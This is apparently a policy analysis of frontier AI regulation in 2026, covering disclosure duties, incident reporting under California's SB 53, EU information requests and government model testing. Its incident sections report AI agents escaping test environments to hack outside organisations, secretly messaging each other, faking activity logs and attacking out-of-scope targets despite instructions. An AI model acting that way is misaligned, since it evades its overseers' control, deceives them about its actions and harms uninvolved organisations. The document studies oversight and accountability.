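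Sunset clauses make more sense for binding limits and for preemption, where a mistake does more harm the longer it lasts. In the earlier example, imposing limits first could be better than requiring reporting first if the government lifted unnecessary limits quickly, and a sunset clause makes lifting them the default. However, if a limit guards against a catastrophe, an accidental expiry could be much worse than an unnecessary extension. In that case, the legislature should set the expiry date well away from budget deadlines and let the limit continue for a short, fixed period if it has not voted by then.

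Audits and release conditions work best as conditional duties, because they are burdensome and may never be necessary. An agency should set technical numbers such as the compute threshold, within bounds fixed by statute. The Commission's delay suggests that the agency also needs a deadline for either changing the number or publishing its reasons for keeping it.

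## Do registries and disclosure duties inform decisions?

Reviewing a law does little good if the government has learned nothing new by then. Reporting and transparency duties should supply new information. In the earlier example of a reporting duty, the result depended mostly on x, the probability that officials catch a danger and limit it before it does harm. Splitting x into parts makes it easier to see where a real disclosure law might fail.

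### Five links between a fact and a decision

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into hospital computer systems. That discovery leads to a useful decision only if five things happen:

1. The duty covers the fact.
2. The developer reports it truthfully.
3. The recipient understands it.
4. Someone has the power to act on it.
5. There is still time to act.

If each link has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Reporting then costs 22.6 − 16 × 0.33, or about 17.4, compared with 20 for doing nothing. At x = 0.6 it cost 13, so the duty has lost more than half of its advantage over doing nothing, even though each link is likely to hold.

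| Strength of the links | x | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 90% | 0.59 | 13.2 |
| All five at 80% | 0.33 | 17.4 |
| All five at 70% | 0.17 | 19.9 |
| Four at 90%, one at 20% | 0.13 | 20.5 |

If four of the five links are at 80%, reporting becomes worse than doing nothing once the fifth falls below about 40%. Spending therefore does the most good at the weakest link, because raising a link from 40% to 80% doubles x, while raising one from 80% to 100% increases x by a quarter.

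These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real law. The test also leaves out one benefit of disclosure. A company may behave more carefully because it expects others to read what it writes.

### Published safety frameworks

Outsiders read the safety frameworks that large developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria, according to *Silent Revision*, a study of how these documents change. The assessment suggests that regulators could use such scores to check whether a framework complies with the law, and that investors could use them to judge a company's exposure to AI risks. The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ in its July 2026 safety index. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left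 to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

The state laws have also influenced what companies publish. On the day the Illinois House passed its AI safety bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports.

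A framework is a poor guide to a company's promises if readers don't notice when it changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced each commitment through successive versions of developers' frameworks. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that a commitment had changed and in which direction.

When companies published an account of revisions to their frameworks, the account did not identify 64% of the 392 material changes. For about half of those, it mentioned only the general type of commitment. For the rest, which made up 30% of all the changes, it did not mention the change at all. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened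 ones.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to mention a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The new version omits the number and the dates, while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

SB 53's duty to justify material changes does not seem to have made revisions easier to follow. Companies left 60% of changes unidentified in the three revisions Zhu examined from before the law took effect, and 67% in the five from afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and one of the later five came from Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover. Nor does the result show violations, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing every change. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, which companies could provide by publishing a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic already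 does this for most revisions, but did not for its largest. Readers could not have identified 58 of that revision's 86 changes from the company's account of them.

One weakness of the study is that Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies studied. The checks produced the most disagreement over whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64% figure is less secure than the 30% figure. Either figure would be a serious problem for the third link. A regulator could fix the problem by comparing the versions itself, and the EU's AI Office is well placed to do so because companies that signed the Code of Practice must send it every update within five business days.

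### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so OpenAI's published framework gave outsiders grounds for a legal complaint in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as its first "High" risk model for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

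OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgement.

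The Midas Project argued that those tests could not settle the matter, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, did not think the wording was unclear.

The Midas Project made its case by comparing two public documents, one containing OpenAI's promises and the other OpenAI's account of what it had done, so it did not need a leak or a right of inspection.

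The last two links were weaker. GPT-5.3-Codex was already on the market, and only the California Attorney General could sue for the penalty. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether the complaint had led to one.

The dispute also shows a drawback of letting companies write the promises that bind them. If OpenAI had promised less, the Midas Project would have had no grounds for its complaint. A company's lawyers may conclude that a vague framework carries the least legal risk, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard to prevent one.

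### Model transparency reports

Judging a report on a model is harder than checking a promise, because the reader has to work out what the company omitted. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other American universities have published in three editions since 2023, tries to measure these omissions. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 edition as the current one.

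*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources behind the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and collected the information themselves for six that did not.

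Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points from 2024, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

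Part of the fall probably comes from stricter scoring, since the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Testing is the weakest part of these disclosures for anyone deciding whether a model is safe. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A reader who sees a high score therefore can't tell whether the model can solve new problems or was trained on the answers.

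The researchers finished the index before SB 53 took effect, and many of its indicators cover subjects that SB 53 does not, such as energy use, so it does not show how well the law works. It is more useful as a baseline for what companies disclosed when they were legally required to disclose little. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, but they may have already been more open before they signed.

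Wan and colleagues also write that their 2023 edition contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. If so, evidence of what companies were keeping secret helped legislators decide what to make them disclose.

### California's confidential risk summaries

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries that cover models in internal use, which public reports can miss, so the first link is fairly strong.

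The second is weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. A false summary could still expose a developer to penalties, but only if someone discovered it was false.

California is still building its ability to understand the disclosures it receives. In February 2026, with the law already in force, the office had not released its official reporting system and was giving companies contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It has since opened a secure portal. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident information among the choices facing the state. One of their co-authors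 has joined the office, so it is gaining at least some specialist staff.

The fourth link is the weakest. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that the legislature left out the shutdown requirement in the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and also dropped a provision letting the Attorney General make rules. If a developer truthfully described an alarming model, SB 53 would not let the state order the developer to stop using it.

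The state may also learn of a danger up to three months late if it appears just after a quarterly summary. In three months, the length of software task that models can complete would grow by about 64% if it doubles every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates.

On its public page about the portal, Cal OES does not say how many summaries it has received or mention any decision that followed from one. Officials may still have used the summaries, but because these are confidential, an outsider would struggle to trace a decision to one. California could easily fill this gap by publishing how many summaries it received and how often officials asked questions, warned another agency or did nothing.

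### The European Commission's first information requests

EU officials have acted both on what companies disclosed and on what they failed to disclose. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had confirmed the first use of the new powers.

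Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one of which went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The disclosure duty helped officials decide whom to ask, because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary.

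The other set concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models in use. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies' AI agents had broken into outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The AI Office had read the documents that the two companies volunteered and judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

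This decision followed from disclosure, but it was a decision to ask for more. Seven weeks after sending the requests, the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, the news site Arab48 reported, and the requests did not mean that any company had broken the law. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers the agents' break-ins at all, according to Bot Mutiny.

The other links are stronger than in California, because a company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine and the Commission can evaluate, restrict or recall a model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, states that a scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission and that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' claims. Even so, a review that takes months may finish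 after the company has replaced the model with a more capable one.

### Registries and China's filings

The registries in New York and Illinois do not start until January 2027, so they have not yet informed any decision. They will mainly hold names, addresses and owners, which help a regulator find the right company once something else has raised a concern but do not show whether a model is dangerous.

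That will matter more as the number of developers grows. Only a handful of models now exceed the states' threshold of 10^26 computing operations, but analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's duty to notify the Commission about models above its own threshold is more informative, because officials learn from it that a powerful model exists or soon will.

China's regulator must clear public services before launch, so it has both the power and the time to act on a filing. The system's main weakness is its limited coverage, because the tests largely concern forbidden content and models in internal use are exempt. Companies also run the tests themselves, so the regulator depends on their honesty unless officials repeat the tests. The filings can therefore inform decisions about what a chatbot may tell the public, but they reveal little about whether the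 underlying model could attack a power grid.

### Who should receive what?

Most of these laws send information either to one government body or to everyone. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing it among governments, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society.

| Kind of information | Examples | Recipients |
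|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, computing power, expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Safeguards | Protection against misuse, security standards, internal reviews | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

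A government body should receive this information only if it can keep secrets, understands the technical content, has the resources and legal authority to respond, and can act impartially. Kolt and colleagues doubt that one agency has to do all this. A biosecurity agency, for instance, could read the results of tests on biological weapons. California already divides the work between its Office of Emergency Services and its Attorney General.

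Other developers would receive information only if they contributed their own, which would give companies a reason to take part. Sharing among developers would also strengthen the fourth link, because if one developer reports that its model can break into hospital systems, its competitors can test and fix their own models without waiting for a government order. Governments would know which company sent each report, but the versions for competitors and outside experts could omit the company's name.

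The proposal would be hard to carry out. A description of how a company made its model safer may also reveal how it made the model more capable, and Kolt and colleagues offer no precise rule for separating the two. Each additional recipient also adds to the risk of leaks. The proposal carefully protects commercial secrets, perhaps because Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were based.

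Kolt and colleagues recommend penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting, auditors to detect it, and some protection from lawsuits for companies that report honestly. These measures would help with the second link, but they would not solve another problem the paper raises, which is that a duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing rigorously. A developer that never looked for a danger can truthfully report that it knows of none. SB 53 has this weakness because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report. The EU's rules address the problem more directly by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to test them.

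## Does incident reporting catch the incidents that matter?

Incident reporting should fill some of the gaps that other disclosure duties leave. A company that never tests its model for a danger has no results to report, but an accident can come to light even if the company wasn't looking for it. California's SB 53 has required incident reporting since January 2026, and the requirement had its first big test that July.

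Hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. In the state's view, California's AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report any of this.

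### Why the attack "did not meet the threshold"

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's view at a legislative hearing on 10 August. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he said OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He did not go through the definition of a critical safety incident, but the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows why most of that definition could not apply.

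The part on stolen or altered model weights requires a death or injury, and there is no report that the agents hurt anyone.

The part of SB 53 on catastrophic risk fits the agents' behaviour quite well, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The scale does not fit, because the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Damage to data or software could count towards that total, since the law includes intangible property, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets.

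SB 53 also covers loss of control of a frontier model, which is how most people would describe what happened, but only if at least one person is injured. An AI system can therefore break out of its developer's computers and attack another company for days without causing a reportable loss of control.

The remaining part covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls. It requires no injury, but the deception must show a higher catastrophic risk and occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

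This wording excludes less than KQED reported. KQED said it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer. The exclusion makes more sense for a test like the one Anthropic ran on an early version of Claude Mythos, in which a researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system. Even then, the exclusion doesn't fit neatly, because the model went beyond the researcher's request and found a way onto the wider internet.

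There is also evidence that OpenAI's agents were deceptive. METR, one of the outside groups that OpenAI let investigate, found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR published its findings in late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke.

Whether the attack was reportable as deception may therefore depend on whether it showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents coordinated a cyberattack that nobody ordered. One could also argue that a break-in affecting five datasets is little evidence of whether the same agents could kill 50 people. Under SB 53, the developer makes this judgement first and has no duty to tell the state about an event it decides is not reportable.

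The state's conclusion is defensible, but less clear-cut than officials suggested. Some of the legislature's staff seem to have overlooked the deception rule. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's briefing paper for the hearing, describes a duty to report incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but does not mention deception. The Office of Emergency Services did not change its position after METR's report. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

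That is a reasonable aim for the law, because an AI company whose payroll system is hacked by ordinary criminals has no special reason to tell an AI regulator. But in this case the company's own AI carried out the attack.

### The hearing of 10 August

Snow told legislators that these were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously breaking into the live systems of uninvolved companies. By then, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents. He acknowledged that the state knew about them through voluntary public disclosures, not a reporting obligation.

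Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. He replied, without giving a number, that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI incident had not met the threshold.

Bauer-Kahan doubted that SB 53 was working. She said that no company had met its thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her remark shows that seven months after the law took effect, the chair of a committee overseeing the subject could not tell whether companies were obeying it, though it is not evidence that any company broke the law.

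She also described the law as slightly weaker than it is. She said a loss of control had to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the statute requires only one death or injury. Her main complaint still holds, because a serious cyberattack may cost hundreds of millions of dollars without injuring anyone. She thought the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary accounts than from SB 53.

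Snow said his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. The office had also briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 and was writing procedures for responding to extreme AI incidents. SB 53's yearly review may not help, since it does not cover the definition of an incident.

OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, would not say whether the attack counted as a loss of control. He told the committee that the term had both technical and legal meanings and that the company had not finished its investigation. OpenAI has since called for strengthening SB 53.

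OpenAI's voluntary announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs, where it found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. A confidential report might not have prompted that search. Kyla Guru of Anthropic explained that an outside contractor had left the test connected to the internet by mistake, so the models had not escaped from anything. They attacked organisations whose names resembled those of the fictional targets.

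Anthropic had the evidence in its files before July but did not recognize it. A duty to report within 15 days of "discovering" an incident has no effect in that situation, because the 15 days do not start until the company realizes an incident has occurred.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much broader than SB 53.

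According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the lawsuit but had told investigators about more than 80. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of the incidents.

No court has tested these claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the larger figure comes from cases OpenAI itself reported to the Attorney General's office and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have stayed inside OpenAI's systems. The two totals might also group related events differently.

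OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company said it took the problem seriously and had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists the steps OpenAI cited, including stronger safeguards, detailed technical and independent reports, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI had promised in September to disclose such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

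OpenAI's answer about other labs is partly an argument for a general reporting rule. Anthropic and Meta had incidents too, and a company that publishes more than its competitors can look more dangerous than they do. But OpenAI's answer does not explain the alleged gap between 27 and 80.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The investigation seems to have given the state a much fuller count than SB 53 did, but only after the attack, too late to help prevent it.

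### What a near-miss rule would have captured

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A hypothetical addition to SB 53 could require a report whenever a model entered an outside system without permission, left the environment its developer had confined it to, or interfered with monitoring, regardless of how much damage followed.

Several other reported incidents could test such a rule. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit that four organisations filed against five AI developers, lists further examples, which are also allegations.

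| Event | Would the near-miss rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| May: OpenAI agents reportedly hijack a German website | Yes |
| July: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | Yes, once Anthropic finds out |
| September: an OpenAI agent allegedly leaves its test environment and uses an outside chatbot | Yes |
| OpenAI's AI allegedly tries to hack a university's digital library | Only if it left its test environment, or if the rule covers failed attempts |
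| An Anthropic model allegedly sends a false report to the Philadelphia police | Not unless it had left its test environment to do so |

The false police report shows how hard it is to write the list in advance, because an invented tip can waste detectives' time without anyone breaking into anything. A legislature could add a general category for unauthorised actions that affect outsiders, but a wider category will bring in more trivial reports.

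The best argument for the rule is that it could have required a report before the attack. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. If that activity met the rule's conditions and OpenAI recognised it by the end of the month, the company would have had to report it by 15 June under SB 53's 15-day deadline. The recorded attack activity began on 9 July, more than three weeks later.

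With a report in June, officials could have asked how the agents were getting out and warned other developers. Anthropic might then have searched its logs a month earlier. The report would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because California could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests and nobody knew that Hugging Face would be the target.

The rule would also need to cover less capable models. Guru said one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and suggested that legislators reconsider the training threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with such models but doesn't require it.

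Even under a well-written rule, staff will leave many events unreported. The US health department's inspector general studied this problem in hospitals for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Reviewers identified cases in which hospital care had harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The hospitals' own reporting systems had recorded about 14% of these cases. In 61% of all cases, staff had not thought the event was reportable. In the remaining 25%, they usually reported that kind of event but had not this time.

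An AI company's computers log much of what an agent does, while a nurse has to remember to fill in a form. But the most common reason hospital incidents went unreported was disagreement about what counted, which also kept the Hugging Face attack from being reported under SB 53.

Near misses are more likely to produce at least one report because there are more of them. If each has only a 14% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is 53% after five near misses and 78% after ten. This calculation assumes the chances are independent. If a company has decided to keep quiet, more near misses will not make a report more likely.

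### Who should report, and who should read the reports?

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. They identify seven design choices, including how much harm an event must cause before it counts, whether reporters can remain anonymous and what happens after a report arrives. The right choices depend on what the system is for, so they do not recommend a single design. Punishing negligence requires names and evidence, while learning how accidents happen requires honest accounts from people who may have made mistakes.

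Gailmard, Spence and Ho (2025) take the low-regret view in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, arguing that a government can start with a small reporting system and expand it over time, without necessarily creating a new agency or spending huge sums. Evidence from real accidents would then let policymakers regulate only where existing rules have gaps. The events of July partly support this argument, since a single incident exposed a gap in SB 53, but legislators discovered the gap through voluntary disclosure.

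A reporting rule with a threshold low enough to cover near misses produces more warnings but also more paperwork. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year, the state would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small specialist team could read. But according to the private lawsuit, companies were investigating thousands of events by the autumn. A team that received that many detailed reports might easily miss the important one.

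The state could set the deadline and form of a report by how serious the incident was. A developer might have 72 hours to send a short report if its model had reached an outsider's systems, and could list contained escapes in a monthly summary. Minor events would take companies little work to report, and officials would still see whether they were becoming more common.

SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, which should make companies more willing to describe their weaknesses. But it also prevents other developers and potential victims from learning about those weaknesses unless officials pass on a warning. The law does not require developers to notify an organisation attacked by their model.

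This matters because, as Snow noted, the affected businesses had no idea what was happening. KQED contrasts this situation with California's rule that hacked companies must disclose data breaches. An AI reporting law could require the developer to tell the victim immediately, while keeping the technical details confidential until the weakness is fixed.

Victims can also be useful reporters, since Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. SB 53 lets the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services must review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law.

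People who work in American aviation have a reason to report their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a safety rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. SB 53's reporting section has no similar protection.

The case against OpenAI shows why this choice is difficult. Bonta's most striking figure comes from what OpenAI told his investigators, so other companies may conclude that it is safer to count their incidents less carefully. But a company that could escape all liability by filing a form would have less reason to prevent the next attack.

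The aviation rule suggests a compromise. The state could promise not to fine a company on the basis of a near-miss report that was prompt and honest. Victims could still sue and prosecutors could still act if a model caused damage, and a company that concealed a near miss would lose the protection. Under this rule, OpenAI could have reported an early escape in May or June without risking a fine for what it disclosed, but would still have faced legal action over Hugging Face.

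Pilots send their incident reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. California only partly separates reporting from enforcement. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and does not bring the lawsuits, but it may pass the reports to other agencies. The statute requires the office to review reports but does not require it to find out why an incident happened.

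OpenAI did allow METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate the July attack, and much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from their work. But according to Mission Local, the company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

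An outside group has to accept such terms because the company can refuse it access, but a public investigator with the power to demand documents and interview staff would not have to. Such an investigator would cost more than a reporting portal but would burden companies only after an accident.

### What the experts think

Specialists tend to rate incident reporting highly. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information was one of the three measures that stood out, along with independent audits and risk assessments before release. Agreement that each would be effective exceeded 60% in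 all four risk areas surveyed.

The result shows that support extends well beyond people who study AI for a living. But the survey had only 76 respondents, so even if they had been a random sample of all experts, a figure of 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The experts were also assessing incident reporting in general, in 2024, before any frontier AI law had a track record. Someone can think incident reporting is an excellent measure and still find SB 53's definition too narrow. Expert opinion is useful for choosing which measures to try, but it cannot show how many incidents a particular law will catch.

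### Public incident databases

Researchers counting AI accidents mostly rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database is built mainly from news reports that people submit and editors review. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds news coverage automatically. Both are cheap and don't depend on what AI companies choose to tell a regulator. They are good for finding examples and spotting recurring kinds of failure.

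They are much worse for measuring how often accidents happen, because an event has to become news to be recorded. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably be included, but an agent that escapes inside a company's own network will not be unless the company or an employee talks about it. Coverage also varies by country and language, so a place with few journalists can appear to have few accidents.

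The events of 2026 show that incident counts can be misleading. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might have had failures they had not disclosed. Meta disclosed an incident within weeks. The German website incident happened in May but became public months later. A graph of incidents by publication date would show a sharp rise in the summer and autumn, but part of that rise came from companies searching their old logs and journalists asking more questions.

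A mandatory system could correct some of this bias, because companies would have to report events that nobody outside had noticed. But official figures have their own selection bias, because they include only events that meet the legal definition. If California's Office of Emergency Services keeps to its reading of SB 53 and no other event qualifies, its first yearly summary could accurately record no incidents for 2026.

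## Do government model evaluations change decisions?

A government that runs its own tests on an AI model doesn't have to wait for the developer to notice an incident, decide that it meets a legal definition and report it. It can also look for dangers the developer never tested for, which even a truthful report would leave out.

The developer gives the evaluators access to the model, ideally before release and with some safeguards switched off. The evaluators set it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and read the records of its attempts. They can then change the conditions and test it again. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attack simulated targets outside the scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model still occasionally carried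 out complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the test environment were in scope. So unclear instructions could not explain all of the behaviour. An official who had only a developer's summary could not have checked this.

Testing can replace the first three of the five links between a fact and a useful decision. The result doesn't depend on what a reporting duty covers or on the developer's honesty, except that the developer has to hand over the right model. The evaluators understand the result because they produced it. But someone still needs the power and enough time to act on it.

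### The British and American institutes

AISI is a directorate of the British government's science and technology department. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, more than any similar agency. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. AISI publishes unflattering results about named models but leaves the policy conclusions to others. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that AISI did not present its first trends report as a set of recommendations, although its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. The institute has a direct route to ministers, because its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's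 AI Taskforce in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*.

The American centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much weaker. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has lost staff and has no permanent director. The administration fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. A bill in the House would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre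 needs closer to $100 million.

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers. On paper, the American agreements give officials fairly broad access. When CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said they let officials test models before and after release, including in classified environments. It also said developers frequently supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased.

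The public now learns little from this work, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August. ABC News reports that, according to two unnamed former officials, the centre's leaders were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will tone down findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. Unpublished findings may still influence officials, but nobody outside the government can check whether they do.

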